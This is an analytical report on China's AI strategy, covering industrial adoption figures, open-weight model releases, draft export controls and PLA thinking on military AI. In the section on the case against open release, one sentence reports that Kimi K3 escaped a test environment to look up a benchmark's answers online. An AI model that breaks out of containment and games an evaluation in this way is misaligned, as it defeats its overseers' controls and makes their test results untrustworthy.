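Li Cheng, who thinks China leads in applications, says it has integrated AI into its economy to a greater degree than the United States, according to Chow. Chinese authorities have published several percentages that seem to support this, but they measure different things:

- AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries is above 80%, according to the National Development and Reform Commission, as Xinhua reported in December 2026.
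- AI's penetration rate among major large and medium-sized companies is above 30%, an industry ministry official said in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).
- AI agents cover more than 70% of business activities in "pioneer-level" smart factories, CGTN (2026) reported in June.
- By December 2025, 89.6% of major industrial companies had made digital upgrades, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026).

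The 80% figure is the least useful, because the commission did not define "penetration" in its announcement. If it means that somebody uses AI in 80% of industries, most companies in those industries might still not use it. The 70% figure covers only some of China's most advanced factories, and a digital upgrade need not involve AI.

The 30% figure is the most informative, but reports differ on which firms it covers. Caixin Global (2026) applied it to large manufacturers in March. CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister applied it to "manufacturing firms" in general. Small workshops usually have less money and fewer engineers, so the share among all Chinese manufacturers is probably well below 30%.

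In a direct comparison of the two countries, Microsoft found that 28.3% of people in the United States and 16.3% in China used AI in the second half of 2025. Luong cautions that Microsoft had less complete data for China. Microsoft also counted people instead of companies, which would leave out uses such as cameras that inspect car parts, so China could be behind in chatbots and still be ahead in factories. Testing Li's claim would require asking similar companies in both countries the same question.

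Better figures exist for robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the number of robots factories installed in 2025. An earlier release from the federation compares the number of robots in use with the size of the workforce.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
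| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 166 | 307 |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States and 59% of all those installed worldwide, but the United States still has nearly twice as many robots per factory worker. China has about 2 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), which implies a manufacturing workforce of roughly 120 million.

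The total number of robots matters more for collecting data, while the number per worker matters more for productivity. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and metal and machinery companies installed 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But many industrial robots repeat programmed movements without using AI, so these figures are better evidence of where China could use AI than of where it already does.

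The claim that China has more places to use AI is therefore true of factories. It is less clear for the economy as a whole, because the United States has a huge service sector, with health care alone making up nearly a fifth of GDP. JPMorganChase considers it an open question whether AI will do more for services or for manufacturing. Language models are already good at writing text and code, which favours countries with a lot of office work, while better robots would favour China.

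### Shallow use and subsidised demand

So far neither country can show that wide use of AI has made its whole economy much more productive. In May 2026 JPMorganChase found that the gains had not yet appeared at the macroeconomic level. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). That growth would come from building data centres rather than from using AI. But new technologies often take years to show up in national statistics, so the claim that most gains come from use may still prove right.

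One reason for the delay in China is that companies use AI more in research and marketing than in production. Sinolytics' *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, which uses data from a state research academy, describes this pattern as "high at both ends, low in the middle". Manufacturing's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, but most of these projects improved existing processes without redesigning them.

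Yang says that limitations in large models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, their production lines differ, and each project costs money. This partly supports Huang, because a factory struggling with bad data would gain little from a model six months newer. But it also weakens the argument from China's size, because if every factory needs its own expensive project, more factories also mean more projects to pay for.

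Cai makes a similar point about quality. She told Guancha.cn that having many applications does not mean having many good ones, and that China still has to move from AI that works to AI that is stable and reliable in industry, health care and finance.

Government targets could make shallow use more common. A company with a model voucher may try AI because it is nearly free, and an official with an adoption target has little reason to ask whether the trial was worthwhile. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because they can measure the benefits. Zhu warns against rushing into education, health care and government, where people may put concepts before results.

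Subsidies can lead to capacity that goes largely unused, as with China's data centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, but data centres in these regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity, according to a 2025 report that Luong cites. Subsidies can also be useful, because early customers can help a product become cheaper and better. A good test for AI Plus will be whether companies keep paying for AI after the vouchers run out.

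Chinese employers may also save less from automation than American ones. JPMorganChase mentions two Chinese rulings that companies cannot lay off employees because of AI. Companies can still produce more with the same staff, but they benefit only if they can sell the extra output.

### Can factory data improve general models?

Weinan E, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in September 2025 that progress in AI will depend less on building larger models and more on finding high-quality, diverse data. Chinese factories produce a lot of data, but much of it is not diverse. A million pictures of scratched car doors can teach a model to find scratches but will hardly help it write software or prove theorems.

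Factory data is more likely to help with robots, which have to learn how objects move and break. This is one reason some Chinese scientists see embodied AI as a route to AGI. But a robot that tightens the same bolt all day produces repetitive data too, so China would benefit most from robots that do many different jobs.

Luong thinks Chinese factories may not need to improve general models at all. Researchers at Nvidia have argued that small, specialised models can do most of the routine work in systems of agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If most of AI's industrial value comes from such models, China could gain a lot even if its frontier models remain behind. But American manufacturers can also use small models, including Chinese open-weight ones, so China's advantage would have to come from having more places to use them and better data for adapting them.

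Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, economists at Stanford University, doubt that China has better data. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), they point out that the United States has more scientific publications and internet text to learn from, mostly in English. They also think censorship and bureaucratic barriers reduce the quality of Chinese data. They give the United States the advantage in industrial data too, where China's case is strongest, but offer no figures.

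Their chatbot figures are more damaging to the Chinese argument. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models had between 10 million and 150 million monthly users each. If use improves AI, American companies have a larger feedback loop of their own, which produces data about the general skills where China is behind.

### What if breakthroughs matter more than use?

Guo and Xu also reject the idea that China can lead an industrial revolution by spreading technology well. They argue that such revolutions need strong demand and breakthroughs in technology, business and institutions that build on one another. China has weak consumer spending, too much industrial capacity and falling prices, and AI that helps factories produce more solves none of these problems. High American wages, by contrast, give companies a strong reason to automate.

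The concern about demand is a serious one for AI Plus, but robot purchases are evidence against part of it. Chinese factories are buying far more robots than American factories despite lower wages, and the International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to keep demand for robots growing.

Guo and Xu's historical argument, that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, is weaker. Germany became a leader in chemicals and electrical engineering before 1914 under an emperor who appointed the government, and most British adults could not vote when Britain industrialised.

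Recursive self-improvement would be a bigger problem for Huang's strategy. If American AI began to do AI research itself, the gain from each use could rise much faster in the United States than the number of uses could rise in China. Such an AI might also design better inspection systems, or train robots in simulations, with much less data from real factories, which would weaken China's main advantage.

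Factories would still matter in that case, because somebody has to make the machines that the AI designs. China would also be well prepared to use powerful AI if its developers could match it within a few months. Huang's strategy of "not losing" fails only if the American lead grows too large for Chinese developers to close, or if American companies keep their best systems to themselves for long enough to build industries of their own.

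Cai argues that China can pursue both wide use of AI and frontier development. She told Guancha.cn that "valuing application does not mean abandoning frontier innovation", and that the Chinese and American approaches are converging. China is working on frontier models, basic research, chips and system software, while the United States is trying to catch up in electricity grids and the use of AI in manufacturing.

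The American side of this convergence is still incomplete. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together 17 national laboratories to use AI in science and energy, but Luong found no equivalent for manufacturing or logistics. China's government is more clearly pursuing both research and industrial use. China Daily reported that at a news conference in November 2026, one official at the National Development and Reform Commission said China had built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, and another promised to strengthen basic research and original innovation.

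## Why do Chinese companies release their models openly, and will they continue?

China hopes its AI will be widely used well beyond its own factories. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have all published the weights of powerful models. This seems odd for companies short of chips and money, since training a model is expensive and a competitor can start using it the day it is released. The companies have several reasons, though not all of them apply to every company. In November 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

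### How Alibaba's open releases began

Lin Junyang told the AGI-Next meeting in January 2026 that Alibaba began releasing its Qwen models openly on 3 August 2023. He said "a lot of things came together through chance and circumstance", according to ChinaTalk.

One of the early models had 1.8 billion parameters. Lin's team used it only for trial runs, because they couldn't afford to test every idea on their 7-billion-parameter model, which needs about four times as much compute for the same text. When a junior colleague suggested publishing the small model, Lin didn't see why anyone would want something almost unusable. The colleague explained that many master's and doctoral students couldn't afford experiments on the larger model either, and that the small one would let them graduate on time.

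Users then asked for more sizes and languages. Phone makers told Lin that 7 billion parameters was too big and 1.8 billion too small, so his team made a model in between. Korean developers said Qwen didn't understand any Korean, and friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. By 2025 the Qwen3 models covered 119 languages and dialects.

Lin's story is believable because publishing a model that already existed cost Alibaba almost nothing, though he was speaking in public and helping students is a flattering reason to give. His story explains less well why Alibaba kept releasing so many models. In 2024 the company released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family alone, according to Jin and colleagues.

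### What do the companies gain?

**Outside developers** find faults that a company has missed. Lin gave the example of an image model that could remove a person from a photograph but shifted the rest of the picture slightly, which made the model useless for precise editing. He said his team would never have thought of the problem if users hadn't reported it.

Outsiders also improve the models. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other people had trained further. At every size, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and small models gained the most. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because when many people modify a model, a few versions will score well by luck or because their makers trained them for the test. Still, the original developer can study what worked and use it in the next model.

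**Reputation** is one reason to release models openly, because anyone who doubts a company's claims can test the weights. It matters most to companies that few foreigners have heard of, and it also helps with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in his July 2024 interview that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and that openness earns a company respect. Tang Jie of Zhipu has warned, however, that open releases make China's position look stronger than it is.

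**Cloud sales** give Alibaba a more ordinary commercial reason to release its models openly. A customer who downloads a free model still needs computers to run it, and Alibaba rents them out. Lin said much of Qwen's work was closely tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers. ChinaTalk pointed out in July 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have no comparable business for free models to support.

Chinese companies also release their models openly to attract **wary customers**. A foreign hospital may refuse to send patient records to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the developer never sees the data. A downloaded model also keeps working if a government blocks the online service or the company stops offering it.

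Fear of being cut off from American technology may also make open models attractive within China. Jin and colleagues counted the copies, or "forks", that developers made of language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy events. Weekly forks rose by about 14 per 100 Chinese projects and about one per 100 American projects. The difference is consistent with developers seeking technology that Washington cannot withdraw, but the change is small and the study does not show that US policy caused it.

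**National influence** is the Chinese government's main interest in open models abroad. The founding document of AI Plus called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", and in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open-source development. The United States has a similar interest. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that both governments' AI action plans call for open models, and argues that they are becoming an important source of soft power.

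State support makes openness safer and more attractive for Chinese companies, but Lin's account doesn't suggest that officials told Alibaba to begin.

### Di Dongsheng's plan to win over other countries first

Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials, has a much more ambitious idea of what free models could do. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he likens China's approach to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy in the Chinese Civil War, when the Communists gained strength in rural areas before challenging their enemies in the cities.

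In Di's version, American companies with closed models hold the cities. China lets everyone else use its models for free, which wins over countries and developers and keeps the American companies from becoming monopolies. His argument for spending money on this runs as follows:

1. A developer with more data and more revenue can improve its AI faster.
2. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States.
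3. The country whose AI gets data and revenue from the most of them will win the long competition.
4. China should therefore grab these markets early and as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary".

Di wants the government to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI, including self-driving cars, household robots, teaching and diagnostic systems, and even military systems. He hopes China can lower the price of AI as its factories lowered the price of manufactured goods.

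Di thinks data and revenue will decide the competition, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends the developer neither. Open models attract wary customers because their data stays private. Free models would therefore help the plan only if they led people to buy Chinese cloud services, cars or robots.

Di's plan also depends on his view of American AI. He compares the boom to the dot-com bubble, expects it to burst by 2030, and thinks superintelligence may never arrive. If he is right, cheap Chinese models that are good enough may win. But if American models become much more useful, paying for one could be better than using a free Chinese model.

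Di is gloomy about the technology he wants to spread. He writes that cars put coachmen out of work but created many more jobs for drivers, whereas AI will create few new jobs because robots will even build and repair other robots. He fears a society divided into people who control AI and people it controls. In such a society, having a job would be a privilege, and governments would give the most help to the groups that caused the most trouble. He concludes that the great powers may compete over whose institutions can adapt fastest.

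These fears matter for his own plan because countries with many young people looking for work could lose a lot from the AI he describes. Their governments might have good reasons to refuse it even if it were free.

### How widely do foreigners use Chinese models?

Global Times reported in 2026 that Chinese open-source AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. The total includes downloads in China. The number of users is smaller, because a company whose servers fetch the same model every time they restart can account for thousands of downloads.

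Actual use is more informative. Lin told AGI-Next that Qwen had once ranked second by amount of text processed on OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He admitted he was bragging and added that competition had since become intense.

American companies are among the users. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want limits on such models, so they have a reason to emphasise how widely the models are used, but a few named companies are still better evidence of use than billions of downloads.

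Research papers offer similar evidence. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies used them too. But American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, while often mentioning ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama.

Jin and colleagues think lawyers and worries about regulation keep the names of Chinese models out of patents, so the patents understate commercial use. That is plausible, but companies may also experiment with Chinese models and then choose American ones for their products. The study also found that software developers' use of newly released models grew at a similar rate in both countries at first, then levelled off earlier in the United States.

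The evidence is weakest for developing countries, which matter most to Di's plan. Requests for Urdu show some demand, but in January 2026 Lin said Qwen did not yet cover African languages because data was hard to collect. Phone makers had told him that many Africans still used basic phones. A free model is of little use in such places until someone also provides devices, computing power and training data in local languages.

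### The case against giving models away

Companies earn little directly from releasing a model openly. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and charge for access without having paid for the research.

A very large model gives its developer some protection, because few customers can run it themselves. If each of the 2.8 trillion parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K3 took one byte of memory, an operator would need 35 Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold the model. Most users will therefore rent access, but they don't have to rent it from Moonshot. American cloud companies have far more chips and are well placed to take that business.

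Openness also helps rivals by letting them study a published model, train it further and copy its methods. Rivals can also release their own models openly. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia and other American technology companies now argue that the United States needs widely used open models of its own, and the US Department of Energy has begun an initiative to support them for science. If American developers release equally good models, Chinese ones will lose much of their appeal to foreign customers.

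The most serious objection to open release is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company that sells access online can block a criminal's account or add new safeguards for everyone, but users of open weights can keep the old version or remove its safeguards. An early warning came in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

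### Moonshot opens its best model and Alibaba closes its own

Moonshot tried to keep the benefits of openness while reducing this danger. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, amid growing fears that AI could make hacking much easier, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Before training the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks. It then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin reports the results:

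| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training in coding and hundreds of other fields. A model that gets much better at finding and fixing bugs probably gets better at exploiting them too, even if its training includes few examples of attacks.

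Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own test it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model was already slightly better at hacking. The protection may not last, because others can train K3.1 Pro on the missing material. That takes more effort than removing a model's refusals, but much less than building such a model from scratch.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Andreas Maier, 2026) notes that the model was "open-weight" only in intention at launch, because Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November but had not yet done so. Moonshot kept the promise, and the delay gave it 12 days in which nobody else could sell access to the model.

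In mid-November, by contrast, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

If cloud sales are the main reason for openness, Alibaba should gain more than Moonshot from giving models away, because it has a large cloud business. The most likely explanation for the split is that a cloud company gains from free models only until it has one good enough to attract customers by itself. If Alibaba published its best model, rival clouds could offer it too. Alibaba also has falling profits and large data centres to pay for. Moonshot has no cloud business to protect and may need foreign developers' attention more.

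Beijing's new export rules probably did not cause the split. ChinaTalk already described Qwen as closed in July, three months before the rules appeared, and wrote that Chinese developers had begun closing models to make money. It described the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as sincere believers in open source who still needed to pay for research. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, saw no national strategy to undercut American companies with free AI, but he thought one might emerge and would cost much less than China has spent on cars, solar power and chips.

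### What do the draft export controls say about open models?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed prohibiting or restricting the export of 40 more technologies. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence.

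For restricted models, the rules depend on whether the technology itself leaves China. The commerce ministry explained the main cases in published answers to reporters:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a link to other companies' software | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
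| Publishes the model openly | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says the company should get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applies. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

This makes it easier to release a model to the whole world than to install it for one foreign bank, which makes sense if Beijing wants the influence that comes with open models but also wants to know who is making private deals. The ministry promises extra help for exports to members of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization when they need the technology for training and joint projects. China could use easier access to reward friendly governments.

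The October draft is much milder than the limits on foreign access that officials were considering in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had discussed those limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and that they might have covered even unreleased models. Trivium China, a consultancy, said at the time that Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks. The October draft mostly favors competitiveness.

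Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while they wait for the final rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, six days after the requirement began, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far registration seems to let officials watch open releases without stopping them.

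The largest uncertainty is how broadly the ban on technology that generates malicious code would apply. It could cover only tools built for hacking or any general model that is good enough at it, and the ministry did not clarify this in its answers. Moonshot's cuts might help it comply, although it began making them before the draft appeared.

### What would show a change of course?

In July, four ChinaTalk writers discussed what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Three put the chance of an open release with little interference at 20%, 35% and 45%. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. Schneider argued that the benefits of openness, such as a better image abroad, are spread thinly, while the harms fall on security agencies that don't want their enemies to have hacking tools.

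Events since then favour the optimists. K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for a month, roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December cyberattack tests. But a model that finds serious flaws in Chinese government systems could still change officials' minds.

The clearest sign of a change in Beijing's policy would be a final list that replaces automatic licences for open releases with case-by-case approval. Officials could also restrict releases without new rules, by leaving a company's registration unanswered or interpreting the ban on malicious code broadly. Outsiders would then see a company promise weights by a certain date and miss it without a technical explanation. One missed date would mean little, but several companies missing theirs at once would be hard to explain any other way. Limits on foreigners' access through apps and websites would be an even bigger change, because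 the draft does not restrict that access.

A company that became less open for commercial reasons, by contrast, would probably keep selling its best model abroad while publishing only smaller or older ones, or wait months rather than days after a model's launch to publish its weights. Alibaba has already moved partly in this direction. It would matter more if DeepSeek or Moonshot did the same, because Chinese open models would then no longer be close to the frontier. If Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-Max after a few months of exclusive sales, that would suggest Chinese companies had settled on a compromise of selling their best models first and giving them away later.

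## How do Chinese military writers judge the balance with the United States?

Open-weight models also interest China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which can run them on networks cut off from the internet. Most of the Chinese defence experts whose work outsiders have studied closely thought the United States was ahead in military AI, but saw AI as a rare chance to catch up. They wrote less about chips than company founders do, and more about poor data, weak networks and machines that officers cannot trust.

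### What is intelligentized warfare?

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to the Georgetown University study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). Mechanization supplies the tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them so commanders can share information and strike precisely. Intelligentization adds AI to weapons, command and decision-making.

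Xi told the PLA to speed up this last phase in 2017. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who had served on the staff of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a bend gives the car behind a chance to pass.

The PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and Bresnick considers its definitions deliberately vague. Outsiders therefore rely on journals and on PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper. The newspaper's column on intelligentized warfare had run for more than 70 instalments by April 2023, according to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article from January 2025.

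### Faster decisions and cheaper weapons

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. In Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, he counts 132 that mention intelligentization and finds four main uses for AI:

| Use | Articles | What the writers expect |
|---|---|---|
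| Command decisions | 40 | Quicker plans and forecasts of how a battle will go |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Swarms, surprise attacks and long missions in dangerous places |
| "Cognitive" operations | 14 | Propaganda and disinformation fitted to each audience |
| Sensing | 10 | One picture of the battlefield from satellites, radar and other sources |

Speed matters most to these writers. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) estimated that forces needed about three days to observe the enemy, decide and act in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost at once.

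The figures aren't directly comparable, since a drone that attacks what it sees needs far less coordination than an air campaign. But the United States led all of the first four wars, which helps explain why Chinese writers measure China against it. CNA (2026), an American defence research organisation, finds that Chinese analysts want the PLA to complete its "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, faster than the US military can.

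Some PLA Daily writers expect AI to take over command in three stages. In the first, a commander asks a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model turns the commander's instructions into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operations. In the last, AI dominates decisions during the fighting too.

These writers take encouragement from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and then beat AlphaGo, which had studied them. If AI could learn warfare the same way, the PLA's lack of combat experience would matter much less. But Go has fixed rules and every game has a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games. No existing simulator can reliably predict who would win a war.

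### The obstacles that Chinese experts described in 2020–2022

Bresnick's study of Chinese doubts is still the most detailed, although its material is now old. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published between January 2020 and December 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 were by people with other or unknown affiliations.

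Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

Data was one of their main worries. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them, so other units couldn't use them to train AI. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even real combat would produce confusing data, because the enemy would use decoys and camouflage, and nobody could be sure afterwards what each sensor had seen.

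The experts also doubted that the data would arrive in time. Drones produce more video than military networks can easily carry, enemies can jam the links, and radio hardly works under water. The vice-chairman of an industry association said Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones.

A more basic difficulty was that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. The PLA also lacked common testing standards, and developers were building incompatible systems.

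Finally, many experts did not trust the AI itself. A neural network can recommend an attack without giving reasons that an officer can check. An enemy may have corrupted its training data, or may show it an image designed to cause mistakes. The experts expected soldiers to use such systems badly or not at all.

Only a few of the papers mentioned chips, because nearly all appeared before Washington restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. Later writers outside China give chips more weight. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, argues that American technology controls are among the reasons the PLA cannot soon overcome its disadvantage. Laboratories that support the PLA seem to face the same chip shortage as Chinese companies. At least seven such laboratories at universities have tried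 to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to Sizov (2026), who summarises Bloomberg reporting for a Ukrainian news site.

### What has changed by 2026?

Newer Chinese texts treat military AI more as something other armies already use than as a future prospect. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that in April 2026 a PLA Daily commentator called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point". The commentator said it was the first war in which AI had been part of the whole cycle, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. The commentator argued that the PLA should adopt AI faster.

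Chinese military writers are also paying more attention to how to make all the parts work together. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers for RAND, an American research organisation. It found that the PLA wants to strengthen its kill chains by using AI throughout them, combining information from land, sea, air and other domains, getting many AI agents to cooperate, and transmitting data better. It also found that many decision-makers were starting to recognise that connecting everything could give an enemy new places to attack.

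The old worry about data has grown. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), the political scientist Jaehwan Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles linking AI to the quality or management of data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warned of "high score, low ability" models, which do well in evaluations because their training and tests are too narrow.

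### Civilian suppliers, open models and swarms

One remedy is to buy from civilian companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identifies 1,560 winning organisations. Traditional defence companies still lead, but newer suppliers and research institutes also play an important role.

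These suppliers can now build on DeepSeek's cheap models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the PLA wants to base intelligentized warfare on low-cost AI that China controls. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Reuters reports that the state arms maker Norinco has shown off the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek.

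The PLA uses other Chinese models too. In November 2026 the two House committee chairs who complained about American companies using Chinese AI also reported on its military uses. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises their findings:

- The PLA has used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in training for cyberattacks.
- It has explored running these models, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks, for writing software and for AI agents.
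- It is interested in using commercial AI to write medical records and support doctors' decisions.
- People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. What they discussed is unknown.

The chairs cite procurement records, which are better evidence than an anonymous claim, but a request shows only what a unit wanted to buy. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and noted that the extent of deployment is a state secret.

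The US military can download the same open models, so DeepSeek alone cannot give the PLA an advantage. Any advantage would have to come from better data or from integrating the model into weapons and command systems more skilfully, which is where Chinese experts think the PLA is weak.

Simulation is the main proposed substitute for combat experience. PLA writers hope generative AI can quickly build a simulated battle from a plain-language description, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Others suggest methods that learn from few examples, or that apply what a model learned from one kind of data to a similar problem. These methods can get more out of scarce data, but a simulation contains its makers' assumptions. If Chinese officers are wrong about how an American fleet would react, an AI trained on their simulations will make the same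 mistake, perhaps with more confidence.

The last remedy is to use many cheap machines in place of a few excellent ones. Some of Bresnick's experts wanted to use large numbers of ordinary sensors to make up for their lower quality, much as Huawei links many weaker chips. PLA Daily writers hope that swarms of simple drones, like bees, will show a collective intelligence that no single one has. Some also imagine unmanned craft that attack ships from the deep sea, which would help a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

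Swarms need good networks, however, because the drones constantly exchange data. The drones must also be able to act on their own when the links fail. In April 2023 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that unmanned platforms still had little intelligence or autonomy and were poorly matched with crewed ones. The PLA has since put much more emphasis on unmanned platforms. They were the focus of its September 2025 parade, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade does not show how well they would work under jamming, though.

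### Do the writers exaggerate American strength?

Some of these writers have a reason to say that China is behind. An engineer who writes that China lags in sensors, and then recommends more research on them, may be asking for money. The clearest case is the vice-chairman of the sensor association, who called for an industrial policy that would fund companies like those he represents.

American officials and executives have similar incentives, and they often warn that China is ahead. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said that the United States had already lost the AI fight. Like the Chinese experts, he was giving his government a reason to spend more, though he and they cannot both have been right if they were judging the same thing.

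Chinese military writers also have reasons not to exaggerate the PLA's weaknesses. Criticising the PLA in print can damage an author's career, and censors can remove the article. Bresnick adds that the journals are mainly for other Chinese defence experts, who would be hard to mislead about their own field. Complaints about paper records at a naval academy are also too specific and embarrassing to look like a budget tactic.

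The experts also see weaknesses in the US military. Some noted that it had delayed expanding its unmanned forces because its systems did not work together well enough. PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at an air base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced armies are vulnerable.

A more likely source of error is that Chinese analysts know the PLA's problems from daily experience but know the US military largely from what it publishes. CNA reports that they closely follow American concepts such as Mosaic Warfare, a plan to combine many small systems in flexible ways, and Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors and weapons across the services. If the analysts compare what the PLA has with what the Pentagon hopes to build, they will overestimate the gap without meaning to.

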